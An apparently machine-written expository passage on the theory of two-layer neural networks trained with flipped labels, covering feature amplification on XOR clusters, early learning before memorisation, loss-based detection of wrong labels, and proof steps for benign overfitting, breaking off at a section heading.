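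Suppose the same neuron has a cosine of 0.0025 with μ₂, so that it is active on 77% of the cluster at μ₂ and 23% of the cluster at −μ₂. These examples have the label −1, so they push a positive neuron away. Each cluster contains about n/4 examples. With no flipped labels, the coefficients in the square bracket, in multiples of n/4, are 0.87 for μ₁ and −0.55 for μ₂. The step is much longer than the starting weight vector, so it sets the neuron's direction. The neuron's cosine with μ₁ rises from 0.005 to 0.85.

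Frei and colleagues call this alignment random feature amplification. They prove that one training step raises the cosine between nearly every neuron and a suitable centre from order 1/√p to at least a constant independent of p. From then on, each of these neurons is active on every training example in that centre's cluster and on none in the opposite cluster.

### The later steps

After one step, the neuron in the example has a cosine of −0.53 with μ₂. It therefore responds to the cluster at −μ₂, where a positive neuron raises the output even though the label is −1. Further training corrects this. The cluster at −μ₂ pushes the neuron away until its component along μ₂ becomes positive. The cluster at μ₂ then activates the neuron and pushes it back. At every step, the cluster at μ₁ pulls the neuron toward μ₁.

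The table tracks this neuron's components in units of αa_j/8. The calculation treats each cluster as a single point after the first step and keeps all loss weights at 1/2.

| Steps | Component along μ₁ | Component along μ₂ | Cosine with μ₁ | Cosine with μ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.55 | 0.85 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 2.87 | −0.55 | 0.98 | −0.19 |
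| 10 | 9.87 | 0.45 | 0.999 | 0.05 |

The component along μ₂ keeps moving back and forth within fixed limits, and becomes unimportant only because the component along μ₁ keeps growing. The proof shows that the component along the wrong pair of centres never exceeds 3α|a_j|, while the component along the right centre grows by at least a fixed amount per step.

Both facts are necessary. Frei and colleagues give the example of a network where half of the positive neurons point along μ₁ + 100μ₂ and the other half in the opposite direction, while the negative neurons point along μ₂ and −μ₂. Every positive neuron is active on exactly one of the clusters at μ₁ and −μ₁, as it should be. But the positive neurons respond far more strongly to the clusters at μ₂ and −μ₂, so the network misclassifies both.

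When both facts hold, the positive neurons together contribute roughly |⟨μ₁, x⟩| and the negative ones roughly −|⟨μ₂, x⟩|, so the network predicts approximately the sign of |⟨μ₁, x⟩| − |⟨μ₂, x⟩|, as the four-neuron solution does.

### The theorem

The theorem holds for every sufficiently large constant C, under these assumptions:

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Input dimensions | p ≥ C log²(n/δ) and p ≥ C log(m/δ) |
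| Individual noise | σ² ≤ 1/(C²p) |
| Training examples | n ≥ C log(m/δ) |
| Noise rate | η ≤ 1/C |
| Neurons | m ≥ C log(1/δ) |
| Starting weights | 0 < ω² ≤ 1/(C⁴mp) |
| Step size | 1/(2√C) ≤ α ≤ 1/√C |

After 1 + 1/(4α) steps, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the network fits every clean example and no noisy one. Its test error against observed labels is at most

η + C√(log(1/δ)/n).

If the flips are independent of the input, the error against true labels is at most the second term divided by 1 − 2η. The individual noise can follow any log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm) with mean zero and equal variance in all directions, not only a Gaussian. The number of steps depends only on α, and neither p nor m appears in the error bound.

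The bound on test error holds because the trained network's weights are small in total and its margin on every clean example exceeds a fixed positive number. A standard argument then bounds how much worse such a network can do on new inputs than on the training set.

Frei and colleagues also prove that the hidden layer's outputs change by a large factor relative to their starting values, and that this factor grows without limit as the starting weights shrink. This is weaker evidence of feature learning than the result about cosines, which concerns direction alone. A neuron's output would also change by a large factor if its weights grew a hundredfold without changing direction.

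In an experiment illustrating the theorem, 500 neurons were trained on 5,000 two-dimensional examples, with σ² = 1/50 and 15% of the labels flipped. After 3,000 steps, the network fitted every clean example and no noisy one, and its decision boundary was simple. At the step size used, 0.05, the theorem's stopping time is only six steps, so the behaviour can last much longer than the proof covers.

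The illustration shows little about memorisation, however, because the network probably could not have fitted all the noisy examples. It had 1,000 trainable weights for 5,000 examples, and the noisy examples lay among many clean ones in a plane. Training also had little alignment to add, because in two dimensions a random neuron already has a cosine of about 0.7 with one of the centres.

### Why flipped labels slow a neuron without turning it

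A noisy example activates mostly the same neurons as the clean examples in its cluster and pulls them along the same line, but in the opposite direction. If label flips are independent of the input, they multiply the coefficients of both μ₁ and μ₂ in the first step by about 1 − 2η. At η = 0.15, all the components in the table shrink to 70% of their values, but the direction of the step stays the same, so the cosines do not change.

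This holds exactly only while the loss weights are equal, and they become unequal as the neurons grow. Early stopping limits the ratio between them to at most e², about 7.4, because no output exceeds 2 in absolute value up to the theorem's stopping time. The condition η < 1/(1 + τ) from the previous section then implies that the pull keeps its sign in every cluster where fewer than about 12% of the labels are wrong.

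The proof uses much coarser bounds. It gives noisy examples the largest possible loss weight, 1, and clean ones only about 0.07, and it loses further factors in other steps. One of its inequalities requires 2|N|/n ≤ e⁻²/128, where |N| is the number of noisy examples, which allows at most about 0.05% of the labels to be wrong. The illustration has 15%. The theorem requires η to be below 1/C but doesn't give a value for C.

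The theorem has to limit the fraction of wrong labels to well below one half, because it allows an adversary to choose which labels are wrong. An adversary who can corrupt an eighth of all labels could put all the errors in one cluster and make its labels completely random, so no method could learn that cluster's true label.

Other constants are also far from practical values. The proof's "constant width", for example, works out to more than 10²² neurons. These figures come from combining worst-case bounds and are not estimates of where learning would fail.

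### The signal is very strong

A calculation with the neural tangent kernel suggests that a lazy network would also succeed on clusters this tight. At initialization, two inputs at an angle of θ degrees both activate a fraction 1/2 − θ/360 of the neurons. This fraction is nearly one half for inputs from the same cluster and nearly zero for inputs from opposite clusters. Inputs from perpendicular clusters have an inner product near zero. Each example therefore influences almost only its own cluster, and a lazy network would in effect take a majority vote of the labels in each cluster.

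The formula of Refinetti and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. With centres of length 1, P random features beat guessing when 1/σ is much larger than √p / min(P, n)^{1/4}. The theorem assumes that 1/σ is at least C√p, which exceeds this threshold for any P and n.

The objection is therefore right that these data do not require feature learning. The theorem proves that feature learning still occurs in a network of finite width with some labels wrong. The evidence that XOR clusters can require feature learning comes from settings with weaker signals, and Refinetti and colleagues obtained their evidence with correct labels and a fresh example at every step.

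### The second layer is fixed

The argument about which clusters attract a neuron relies on the output weights being fixed. Later work with flipped labels, including *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), has often kept this simplification.

Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, train both layers at once and also do not assume a strong signal. All p coordinates of their inputs are independent standard normal draws, so the inputs do not form separate clusters. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates have opposite signs and −1 if they have the same sign. "Zero margin" means that there is no gap between the classes, so many inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary.

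Neurons still end up in four groups, pointing along (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the first two coordinates, but they get there gradually. Early in training, each step multiplies a typical neuron's component along its eventual direction by about 1 + 0.25α, while its component along the wrong pair of directions stays close to its small initial size. The growing component starts about √p times smaller than the rest of the neuron, so it takes on the order of (log p)/α steps to become dominant.

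Individual neurons then grow at different rates, so Braun and Imaizumi track the total strength of each group and prove that the four totals remain nearly equal. This balance keeps the decision boundary in the right place even though individual neurons differ widely.

The number of examples needed is p times a power of log p, which is close to the known lower bound for methods of this kind. Inputs at a fixed distance from the boundary are almost certain to receive the correct label. The bound on the average loss is much weaker, falling only like 1/√(log log p). Increasing p from a million to a trillion lowers this expression by about 11%.

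The theorem assumes correct labels. In the experiments, flipping only 5% of them significantly reduced test performance, although the decision boundary shifted only slightly. The lack of a gap between the classes is a more likely cause than memorisation, which is unlikely because the algorithm draws a fresh batch of examples at every step. Without a gap, even a slight shift of the boundary passes over many inputs, whereas it would change no predictions if the clusters were tight and far apart. The tolerance for wrong labels in Frei and colleagues' illustration may therefore come as much from the wide gaps between clusters as from the way the neurons learn.

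Braun and Imaizumi and Yeom and colleagues both train the second layer, but neither paper proves anything about flipped labels.

### Nothing is proved after the stopping time

Frei and colleagues stop training early so that the clean examples keep enough loss weight to continue moving the neurons, and so that the total size of the network's weights stays bounded, as the test-error argument requires.

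In a separate experiment with 400 neurons and 15% of the labels flipped, training continued for longer, until the network began to fit the wrong labels. When n was much larger than p, test accuracy against the observed labels then fell. When p was much larger than n, accuracy stayed at 85%, the highest possible value, even after the network had fitted every label.

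## Why flipped labels are fitted later when the signal is strong

When n·SNR² is well above 1, the first gradient step does not fit the flipped labels, but further training on the logistic loss usually does. A model with three scores is enough to explain how this happens and how long it takes.

### A reduced model of training

Take the linear unit f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ again, starting from w = 0, and let t be the number of steps times the step size α. The signal score s = ⟨w, μ⟩ is what μ contributes to the output, and it favours the true label of every input. The noise score r_i = ⟨w, y_i z_i⟩ is what example i's individual noise contributes, and it favours the observed label. Suppose that all clean examples share one noise score r_c and one loss weight g_c, and that all noisy examples share r_n and g_n. The margins are then

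clean: s + r_c

noisy: r_n − s.

Clean examples push w along μ and noisy examples push it the other way, each in proportion to its loss weight. An example's individual noise raises only that example's own noise score. For small steps this gives

ds/dt = ‖μ‖² [(1 − η)g_c − ηg_n]

dr_c/dt = (p/n) g_c

dr_n/dt = (p/n) g_n,

with g_c = 1/(1 + exp(s + r_c)) and g_n = 1/(1 + exp(r_n − s)).

These equations follow from the data model but leave out the overlaps between different noise vectors and between the noise vectors and μ. These overlaps are roughly √(n/p) times as large as the memorised part of a margin, or about a fifth of it for n = 100 and p = 2,000. The equations are therefore reasonable when p is much larger than n and unreliable when the two are similar.

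### Two time scales

At the start the noise scores are close to zero, so g_n = 1 − g_c and the first equation becomes

ds/dt = ‖μ‖² [1 − η − 1/(1 + exp(−s))].

The signal score s rises until the bracket is zero, at s = ln((1 − η)/η), which is about 2.2 for η = 0.1. At that point each clean example has a loss weight of 0.1 and each noisy one 0.9. Clean examples are nine times as common, so the total pulls of the two groups along μ cancel. The output then corresponds to a 90% probability for the true label, which matches the fraction of observed labels that are correct.

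The signal settles in a time of order 1/‖μ‖². If memorisation is ignored, for η = 0.1 it gets halfway to its final value after 4.4/‖μ‖² and reaches 2.0 after 20/‖μ‖². A noise score grows by at most p/n per unit of time, so it needs a time of order n/p to become comparable with s. The ratio of the second time to the first is n‖μ‖²/p = n·SNR². This ratio, which determines whether the first step fits a flipped label, therefore also determines how long the network predicts the true label before it memorises the wrong one.

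The table gives a numerical solution for n·SNR² = 20 and η = 0.1.

| Time, in units of n/p | Signal score s | Clean margin | Noisy margin | Clean loss weight | Noisy loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | −1.3 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | −1.0 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
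| 10 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The signal quickly fits the clean examples, which then lose most of their loss weight. It also pushes the noisy examples further from their observed labels, so they gain loss weight. By time 0.7, a noisy example has about six times the loss weight of a clean one, and its noise score grows six times as fast. From then on, the signal score barely changes because the few heavily weighted noisy examples nearly balance the many lightly weighted clean ones, so most of the change in a noisy example's margin comes from its own noise. Its noise score overtakes s at time 3.5.

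A stronger signal shortens the first phase but barely delays the second. The noisy examples reach margin zero at time 2.9 when n·SNR² is 5, 3.5 when it is 20, and about 3.6 when it is arbitrarily large. Once the signal has settled, its strength no longer matters because s stays near a level that depends mainly on η. Only a larger n/p delays memorisation substantially.

Memorisation doesn't erase the signal either. Dividing the equations by one another gives s = n·SNR² [(1 − η)r_c − ηr_n] at all times. Over very long training all margins become nearly equal, relative to their size. If that common margin is M, the signal score is

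s = (1 − 2η) · M · n·SNR² / (1 + n·SNR²).

For n·SNR² = 20 and η = 0.1, the signal score is 0.76M. A clean example then gets about three quarters of its margin M from the signal, while the noise score of a noisy example has to be 1.76M to cancel the signal and reach the same margin.

In the reduced model, a noisy example never has a larger margin than a clean one, so the model cannot reproduce Liu and Lu's finding that networks fit wrong labels before correct ones in modular addition. They suggest that wrong labels can receive a larger gradient per example when every step uses the whole training set. Noisy examples also receive larger gradients in the reduced model, but only because the shared signal has already fitted the clean examples.

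### Early learning in a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues proved in 2020 that a linear classifier on two Gaussian clusters goes through both phases, so early learning is not unique to deep networks. In their theorem, n and p grow together, the noise level σ stays fixed, and the centres have length 1. Each label is replaced by a random one with a given probability. Half of the replacements happen to be correct, so the noise rate η is half that probability.

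The theorem requires p/n to be between 1 − η and 1, and σ to be below a constant that depends on η. The proof also assumes η ≤ 1/4. Early learning lasts until the classifier's inner product with the cluster centre reaches 0.1, which takes at least on the order of 1/α steps.

While the classifier is nearly uncorrelated with the centre, all examples have similar loss weights, so each update points roughly towards the correct centre, as in the one-step calculation. Liu and colleagues show that the cosine between the update and the centre stays above 1/6 throughout early learning, whereas a random direction in high dimension would have a cosine near zero.

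Once the classifier correlates with the centre, the clean examples have less weight in the loss gradient, and the updates turn towards directions perpendicular to the centre. If there are enough such directions, the classifier can use them to fit every wrong label. The proof of this part shows that some linear classifier fits all the observed labels, then uses the known result that gradient descent on the logistic loss finds one whenever one exists. Because the proof does not follow the training steps, it gives no estimate of when memorisation happens.

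To show that such a classifier exists, the proof counts labellings. A hyperplane through the origin can produce

2 Σ_k C(n−1, k), with k running from 0 to p − 1,

of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of n points in general position, where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The proof then assumes the worst case, in which the impossible labellings are those with the fewest flips, since these are the most probable. Even so, the probability of an impossible labelling is at most twice the probability that n labels contain n − p flips or fewer. With n = 1,000, p = 850 and η = 0.2, about 200 labels are flipped, and the probability of 150 or fewer is below 1 in 10,000.

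Memorisation is possible under a weaker condition than this one. In the Gaussian model, the components of z_i perpendicular to μ are independent of both the true label and the flip, and their distribution is symmetric about zero. The observed labels are therefore no harder to fit in those p − 1 dimensions than labels drawn by fair coin tosses. By the same counting formula, a hyperplane can almost certainly fit such labels once p is clearly above n/2, whatever the noise rate.

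The proof's bound on the classifier's final angle gives 99.99% accuracy on the mislabelled examples only if σ is below about 0.005. For noise of variance 1, that means ‖μ‖² above about 34,000. The bound is probably loose, since the reduced model shows the same two phases for far weaker signals. But the reduced model does not cover the theorem's range p < n, where noise vectors can no longer be nearly orthogonal.

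### Signal and noise coefficients

In a ReLU network the neurons are active on different examples, so a single signal score does not describe each of them. In the patch model, theorists instead track every neuron's coefficients on μ and on each z_i, scaled as follows:

w_j(t) = w_j(0) ± γ_j μ/‖μ‖² + Σ_i ρ_{j,i} z_i/‖z_i‖².

The sign before γ_j is the sign of the neuron's output weight. The signal coefficient γ_j is approximately the change in the neuron's inner product with μ, counted as positive in the useful direction. The noise coefficient ρ_{j,i} is approximately the change in the neuron's inner product with z_i. All coefficients start at zero.

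With m neurons of each sign and output weights of ±1/m, one step of gradient descent adds

(α‖μ‖²/nm) · [Σ_clean g_i φ′(⟨w_j, ỹ_i μ⟩) − Σ_noisy g_i φ′(⟨w_j, ỹ_i μ⟩)]

to γ_j, and changes ρ_{j,i} by

(α‖z_i‖²/nm) · g_i φ′(⟨w_j, z_i⟩),

upwards if the neuron's sign matches the observed label y_i and downwards if it does not. A downward change soon makes the neuron inactive on z_i, after which φ′ is zero and the change stops. Negative noise coefficients therefore stay small. A neuron of the matching sign that starts out active on z_i stays active, and its coefficient keeps growing.

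*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* uses this decomposition to express the margins, up to a small error, as

clean: average of γ_j + ρ_{j,i} over the neurons with the sign of y_i

noisy: average of ρ_{j,i} over the neurons with the sign of y_i, minus the average of γ_j over the others.

These are the margins of the reduced model, where s is the average signal coefficient and r is the average noise coefficient. As at the first step, both scores grow half as fast as in the linear unit because each neuron is active on only part of the data. The output weights bring the total slowdown to a factor of 2m, but training passes through the same states as in the linear unit.

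Kou and colleagues use the same decomposition for small n·SNR², where the signal barely affects the margins. Then all loss weights stay within a constant factor of each other, and γ_j remains a nearly fixed multiple of the summed noise coefficients. Neither of these two properties holds when n·SNR² is of constant order.

### The two stages in a ReLU network

Han and colleagues assume that n·SNR² is of constant order and that p ≥ Cn². Under these assumptions, the network has fitted every clean example and no noisy ones by the end of the first stage, which lasts on the order of nm/(αp) steps. Signal learning and memorisation both happen on this time scale, since their time scales differ only by the factor n·SNR².

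The proof requires n·SNR² to be at least about 5.2, but flipped labels are already left unfitted after one step whenever n·SNR² exceeds 1/(1 − 2η), which is 1.25 for η = 0.1. Two loose bounds account for most of the gap. The proof compares each signal coefficient with the largest possible noise coefficient instead of averaging over active and inactive neurons, which raises the requirement by a factor of about 2. It also allows loss weights to range from 0.4 to 1 when they are all close to 0.5, which raises it by another factor of 2.5. The same bounds limit the noise rate to about 0.6%.

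In the second stage the training loss falls below any chosen value ε. According to the theorem, the network still fits every clean example at that point and now also fits a constant fraction of the noisy ones. It must actually fit every example once the average loss is below (ln 2)/n, about 0.007 for n = 100, because any example it does not fit has a loss of at least ln 2 and so adds at least (ln 2)/n to the average.

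The difficult step is to show that the noisy examples do not destroy the signal while their loss weights are large. The signal coefficients may fall for a while, but this raises the margins of the noisy examples and lowers those of the clean ones, which brings their loss weights closer together. If the noise rate is small enough, the clean examples then regain the larger total effect on the signal coefficients, which rise again before reaching zero.

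Han and colleagues also simulated the network with n = 100, p = 2,000, ‖μ‖ = 20 and 10% of the labels flipped, so n·SNR² is 20, the value in the table above. The network's accuracy on the noisy examples, measured against their observed labels, first dropped to zero and then gradually rose. The largest signal coefficient was at first well above the noise coefficients, but those of the noisy examples later overtook it. This p is smaller than n², and the noise rate is far above the proof's limit, so the two stages occur well outside the theorem's conditions. Baygorrea and Gomes found the same order in deeper networks in 2026.

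### Finding wrong labels by their loss

A logistic loss of ln 2, about 0.69, corresponds to a margin of zero. At the end of the first stage, every clean example has a loss of at most ln 2 and every noisy example has a loss of at least ln 2, so this threshold separates correct labels from wrong ones. Many practical methods rely on this small-loss rule. In co-teaching, for example, two networks train together, and each learns only from examples on which the other has a small loss.

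The result restates the first-stage theorem in terms of loss, so the rule has the same limits as the theorem. Nobody can compute in advance when the first stage will end on real data, so Han and colleagues suggest watching accuracy on held-out data instead. If n·SNR² is small, the first stage has no end to detect, because the network fits the flipped labels from the first step.

Ranking examples by loss could still separate clean from noisy examples after a fixed threshold stops working. In the table, clean examples have a loss of about 0.14 at time 0.7, and noisy examples about 1.5. At time 10 the network fits both groups and both losses are below the threshold, but they still differ by a factor of nine (0.03 and 0.23). In real data, losses would also vary within each group, and the groups could overlap.

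Liu and colleagues point out a cost of selecting examples this way: the selected ones tend to be easy, so they have small gradients and learning slows down. Their alternative, early-learning regularisation, changes the loss weights instead. It adds to the loss the term

λ · average of log(1 − ⟨q_i, t_i⟩),

where q_i contains the network's current class probabilities for example i, and t_i contains target probabilities computed from its earlier outputs.

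Suppose there are two classes and the target already assigns probability 1 to the true class. Let q be the probability that the network currently gives that class. Without the extra term, a clean example has loss weight 1 − q and a noisy one has loss weight q. The extra term changes these weights to 1 − q + λq and (1 − λ)q. At λ = 1, every clean example keeps a weight of 1, however well the network fits it, and the noisy examples have no influence. This helps only if the early predictions are right, because the extra term reinforces the mistake in the same way when the target favours the wrong class.

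### Whether the second stage does harm

Han and colleagues also prove that the second stage worsens generalisation, with a final error against true labels of at least η/2, or 5% for η = 0.1. This result depends on how they construct test inputs, each of which reuses the noise vector z_i of a randomly chosen training example.

With probability η the chosen example is a noisy one. In half of these cases the new true label equals the true label of that example, and the test input is then a copy of the training input with fresh noise added. The fresh noise barely changes the output, so the network predicts the wrong label it memorised. In the other half, the memorised label agrees with the new true label, and the prediction is right. The error is therefore at least η/2, however strong the signal is.

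This choice imitates irrelevant features that recur in real data. It is fair for near-duplicates of mislabelled examples, but less convincing for something like a common background, which would appear in many training images with different labels, whereas z_i belongs to a single example.

By Kou and colleagues' criterion, fitting is harmless for test inputs with entirely fresh noise when n‖μ‖⁴/p is large. This quantity equals (n·SNR²)² · p/n. It is at least of order n under Han and colleagues' assumptions and 8,000 in their simulation, so fitting should be harmless by this criterion. However, the theorem behind the criterion assumes p ≥ Cn‖μ‖², which does not hold for these data.

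The reduced model allows a direct estimate. On a new input, the output times the true label has mean s and standard deviation

√( s²/‖μ‖² + (n/p)[(1 − η)r_c² + ηr_n²] ).

For the values in the simulation, the mean is about 19 standard deviations above zero at time 0.2, 11 when the noisy examples reach margin zero, and 5.5 in the limit of long training. Memorisation makes the classifier worse, but its final error is below one in ten million.

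When n·SNR² is very large, the final ratio of mean to standard deviation approaches

(1 − 2η)/(2√(η(1 − η))) · √(p/n),

which is 1.33·√(p/n) for η = 0.1. The signal strength has dropped out. A larger ‖μ‖ raises the signal score, but each noisy example then needs a proportionally larger noise score to overcome it. Harmless fitting in this regime therefore requires p to be much larger than n, and n‖μ‖⁴/p alone is misleading, because a large enough ‖μ‖ makes it large even when p and n are equal. The assumption p ≥ Cn² excludes that case.

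A small simulation by Kou and colleagues is consistent with the estimate, though it is a weak test because only about two training labels were flipped. They trained on 20 examples with p = 100, ‖μ‖ = 5 and a 10% noise rate, which gives n·SNR² = 5, and tested on fresh noise. The test error against observed labels settled at about 10%, the lowest possible value, while the training loss went to zero.

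The damage can be noticeable at moderate sizes. In the earlier example with n = 100, p = 500 and ‖μ‖² = 25, n·SNR² is also 5, and the error on new inputs after one step is about 0.001%. The reduced model predicts an error of about 1.5% after very long training, although the overlaps it neglects are not small when p is only five times n.

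## Benign overfitting: why fitting every flipped label can be harmless

A network overfits benignly when it fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still classifies new inputs almost as well as possible. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that classical statistics leads us to expect a model that fits noisy data exactly to generalise poorly. Some of the labels must be wrong for the term to apply, because a network that fits only correct labels has not fitted any errors.

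Early learning concerns the order in which a network fits clean and noisy examples, so it is separate from benign overfitting, which concerns the state in which the network has fitted both. In this section's main theorem there is no early learning, because the first gradient step already fits every flipped label.

### Where the network stores a wrong label

Take the one-step classifier w = Sμ + Σ y_i z_i again, where S is the number of clean examples minus the number of noisy ones. Dividing by S does not change its predictions and gives

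w/S = μ + (1/S) Σ_i y_i z_i.

The first part is the best possible direction. The second part is useless on new inputs, but it lets the classifier fit the flipped labels. The table shows what each part adds to the score in the earlier example with n = 100, p = 10,000, ‖μ‖² = 25 and ten flipped labels. A positive score favours the observed label for training examples and the true label for new inputs.

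| Input | From μ | From the sum of the noise vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training example | about +25 | about +125 |
| Noisy training example | about −25 | about +125 |
| New input | about +25 | typically 12.5 in size, with random sign |

As in the one-step calculation, the 125 is p/S and comes from the copy of the example's own noise in the sum. A new input's noise overlaps with the sum only by chance, and this overlap is smaller by a factor of √(p/n), which is 10 here. Each wrong label therefore has its own direction, which barely overlaps with new inputs. Chatterji and Long compare the irrelevant dimensions to slack variables in optimisation, which let a solution satisfy an awkward constraint without disturbing the others much.

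The learned direction does not have to be close to μ. In this example, the angle between w and μ is about 68 degrees, yet the error against true labels is only about 3%. Chatterji and Long explain this with a majority vote among 100 independent experts, each of whom is right with probability 3/4. Reversing 25 of the votes still leaves the majority right more than 95% of the time. Similarly, a point is classified correctly when the total evidence for its true label exceeds the random part, so the angle alone does not determine the error.

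### The theorem

Frei and colleagues proved in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* that gradient descent on a two-layer network has this behaviour. Their activation is a smoothed leaky ReLU, whose slope always lies between a constant s > 0 and 1. The coordinates of the individual noise are independent and strongly log-concave, which means that their density falls off at least as fast as that of some Gaussian. The theorem holds for every sufficiently large constant C, under these assumptions:

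| Assumption | What the proof uses it for |
|---|---|
| n ≥ C log(1/δ) | The share of flipped labels in the sample is close to η or below it |
| p ≥ Cn‖μ‖² | The signal in the other examples cannot outweigh an example's own noise |
| p ≥ Cn² log(n/δ) | Chance overlaps between examples cannot outweigh it either, even if they all have the same sign |
| ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ) | Every training input has a component along μ with the sign of its true label |
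| η ≤ 1/C | Clean examples outweigh noisy ones even when their loss weights differ |
| α ≤ 1/(Cp²), or less if φ bends sharply | The output changes almost linearly within a step |
| ω√(mp) ≤ α | The first step outweighs the random starting weights |

The conditions in the table don't restrict the width m, so the theorem covers even a single neuron. The theorem also doesn't rely on lazy training, since the first step moves the weights by at least a constant times s‖μ‖ relative to their initial norm, and the weights then grow without limit as the loss approaches zero.

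The conclusion is that for any ε below 1/(2n), after a number of steps of order 1/(α‖μ‖²ε²), the training loss is at most ε and the network fits every observed label. At the same time, its error against observed labels is at most

η + 2 exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)).

Both statements hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The proof gives the same error bound at every step from the first onwards, so training longer to reduce the loss never weakens the guarantee.

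### What the wrong labels cost

To judge this bound, Frei and colleagues compare it with the lower bound mentioned earlier, from Giraud and Verzelen (2018), in *Partial recovery bounds for clustering with the relaxed K-means*. With independent flips added, no method can bring the observed-label error below

η + c exp(−c′ min(‖μ‖², n‖μ‖⁴/p)),

where c and c′ are constants. The assumption p ≥ Cn‖μ‖² makes n‖μ‖⁴/p the smaller of the two terms, so the upper and lower bounds have the same form. No other classifier, including one that avoids fitting the wrong labels, can improve on the network by more than a constant factor in the exponent.

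Such a factor can still be large in practice. An exponent of −10 gives an error of 0.005%, while −1 gives 37%. In the one-step formula for the error, n and η appear only as (1 − 2η)²n, so n examples with noise rate η give the same error as (1 − 2η)²n correctly labelled ones. At η = 0.1, 100 examples are equivalent to 64 clean ones, and at η = 0.3 to only 16. Wrong labels therefore act like a loss of data, and they do no harm when the remaining data would have been enough.

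Fitting flipped labels does this little harm only when the noise is spread evenly over many dimensions. In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) studied Gaussian clusters with flipped labels and noise that varies much more in some directions than in others. They proved that linear classifiers that fit every label can need exponentially more examples than early-stopped ones to come equally close to the optimum.

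### Step one of the proof: the examples barely interact

A gradient step changes the margin of training example k by approximately

(α/n) · [ g_k ‖∇f(x_k)‖² + Σ_{i≠k} g_i y_i y_k ⟨∇f(x_i), ∇f(x_k)⟩ ],

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. The first term is the effect of example k on itself, and the sum is the effect of all the others.

For this network, the inner product of two gradients equals ⟨x_i, x_k⟩ times an average of products of slopes, which lies between s² and 1. Nearly orthogonal inputs therefore have nearly orthogonal gradients whatever the weights are, so the proof works without assuming that the network stays close to its starting point. Up to constants, an example's effect on itself is at least s²p, and its effect on another example is at most ‖μ‖² + √(p log(n/δ)). The two conditions on p keep n times the second bound well below the first.

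Chatterji and Long suspected that the condition p ≥ Cn² log(n/δ) was stronger than necessary. For leaky ReLU networks trained with the hinge loss, *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) weakens this condition to p of order n.

### Step two: no loss weight gets far ahead of the others

As before, noisy examples could gain so much loss weight that they turn the network away from the signal. The loss-ratio bound, which Chatterji and Long introduced for linear classifiers and Frei and colleagues extended to networks, rules this out.

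The bound holds because an example with a larger loss weight gains margin faster and catches up. Suppose first that all inputs are exactly orthogonal and equally long. If one example starts at margin 0 and another at margin 3, the example at margin 0 has more than ten times the loss weight of the other. In the previous section's reduced model without the signal, their margins after a time of 100 n/p are 4.57 and 4.77, and the ratio of their loss weights has fallen to 1.2.

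With nearly orthogonal inputs, the other examples disturb this process slightly. The proof shows by induction that the disturbance is never strong enough to stop the catching up. Whenever the ratio of two loss weights exceeds a certain constant, the next step cannot increase the gap between the two margins. The ratio therefore always stays below

τ = 16C₁²/s²,

where C₁ is a constant that describes how much the lengths and overlaps of the inputs vary.

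The induction replaces the loss weight 1/(1 + exp(margin)) with exp(−margin), which turns the difference between two margins into a simple ratio. The two quantities agree to within a factor of 2 when the margin is positive, so the proof has to show that all margins are positive from the first step onwards. This also establishes that one step fits every label.

### Step three: the clean majority sets the direction

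The next step is to show that the network's average score for the true label of a new input keeps rising. For Gaussian noise and the standard smoothed leaky ReLU there is a shortcut. This activation satisfies φ(u) − φ(−u) = (1 + s)u, and the data model is symmetric, because x with true label +1 is as likely as −x with true label −1. Averaging over such pairs removes the nonlinearity, and the average score is exactly

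((1 + s)/2) · ⟨μ, Σ_j a_j w_j⟩.

Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the y_i x_i to the vector Σ_j a_j w_j, where the weights combine the loss weights with average slopes between s and 1. By the assumption on ‖μ‖, the product ⟨μ, y_i x_i⟩ is within ‖μ‖²/2 of ‖μ‖² for a clean example and of −‖μ‖² for a noisy one. In the worst case, every clean example contributes s‖μ‖²/2, and every noisy one contributes −3‖μ‖²/2 with τ times the loss weight of a clean one. The average score still rises if η is below s/(s + 3τ).

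This argument uses only the number of noisy examples, so the theorem also covers an adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt. However, the limit on that number is very conservative. The published proof requires η to be at most 1/(8τ(1 + 3/s²)), which allows about one wrong label in 100,000 when s = 0.5 and C₁ = 4. For the same slope, *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* allows about 12%, in the limit of long training and with random flips.

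### Step four: the score grows fast enough relative to the weights

The relevant quantity for test error is the normalised margin, which is the average score for the true label divided by the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix. A positive average score alone does not ensure low test error, because the score varies between inputs, and larger weights make it vary more.

Let ḡ be the average loss weight at a given step. By step three, the average score grows by at least a constant times α‖μ‖²ḡ. The weight matrix grows in length by at most a constant times α√(p/n)·ḡ. The factor √(p/n) comes from Pythagoras' theorem: each example's gradient has a length of about √p, but the average of n nearly perpendicular vectors of that length is shorter by a factor of √n. The loss-ratio bound matters here too, since a single dominant example would remove this averaging. Dividing the two growth rates shows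 that the normalised margin is at least a constant times

‖μ‖² √(n/p).

### Step five: few new inputs fall below zero

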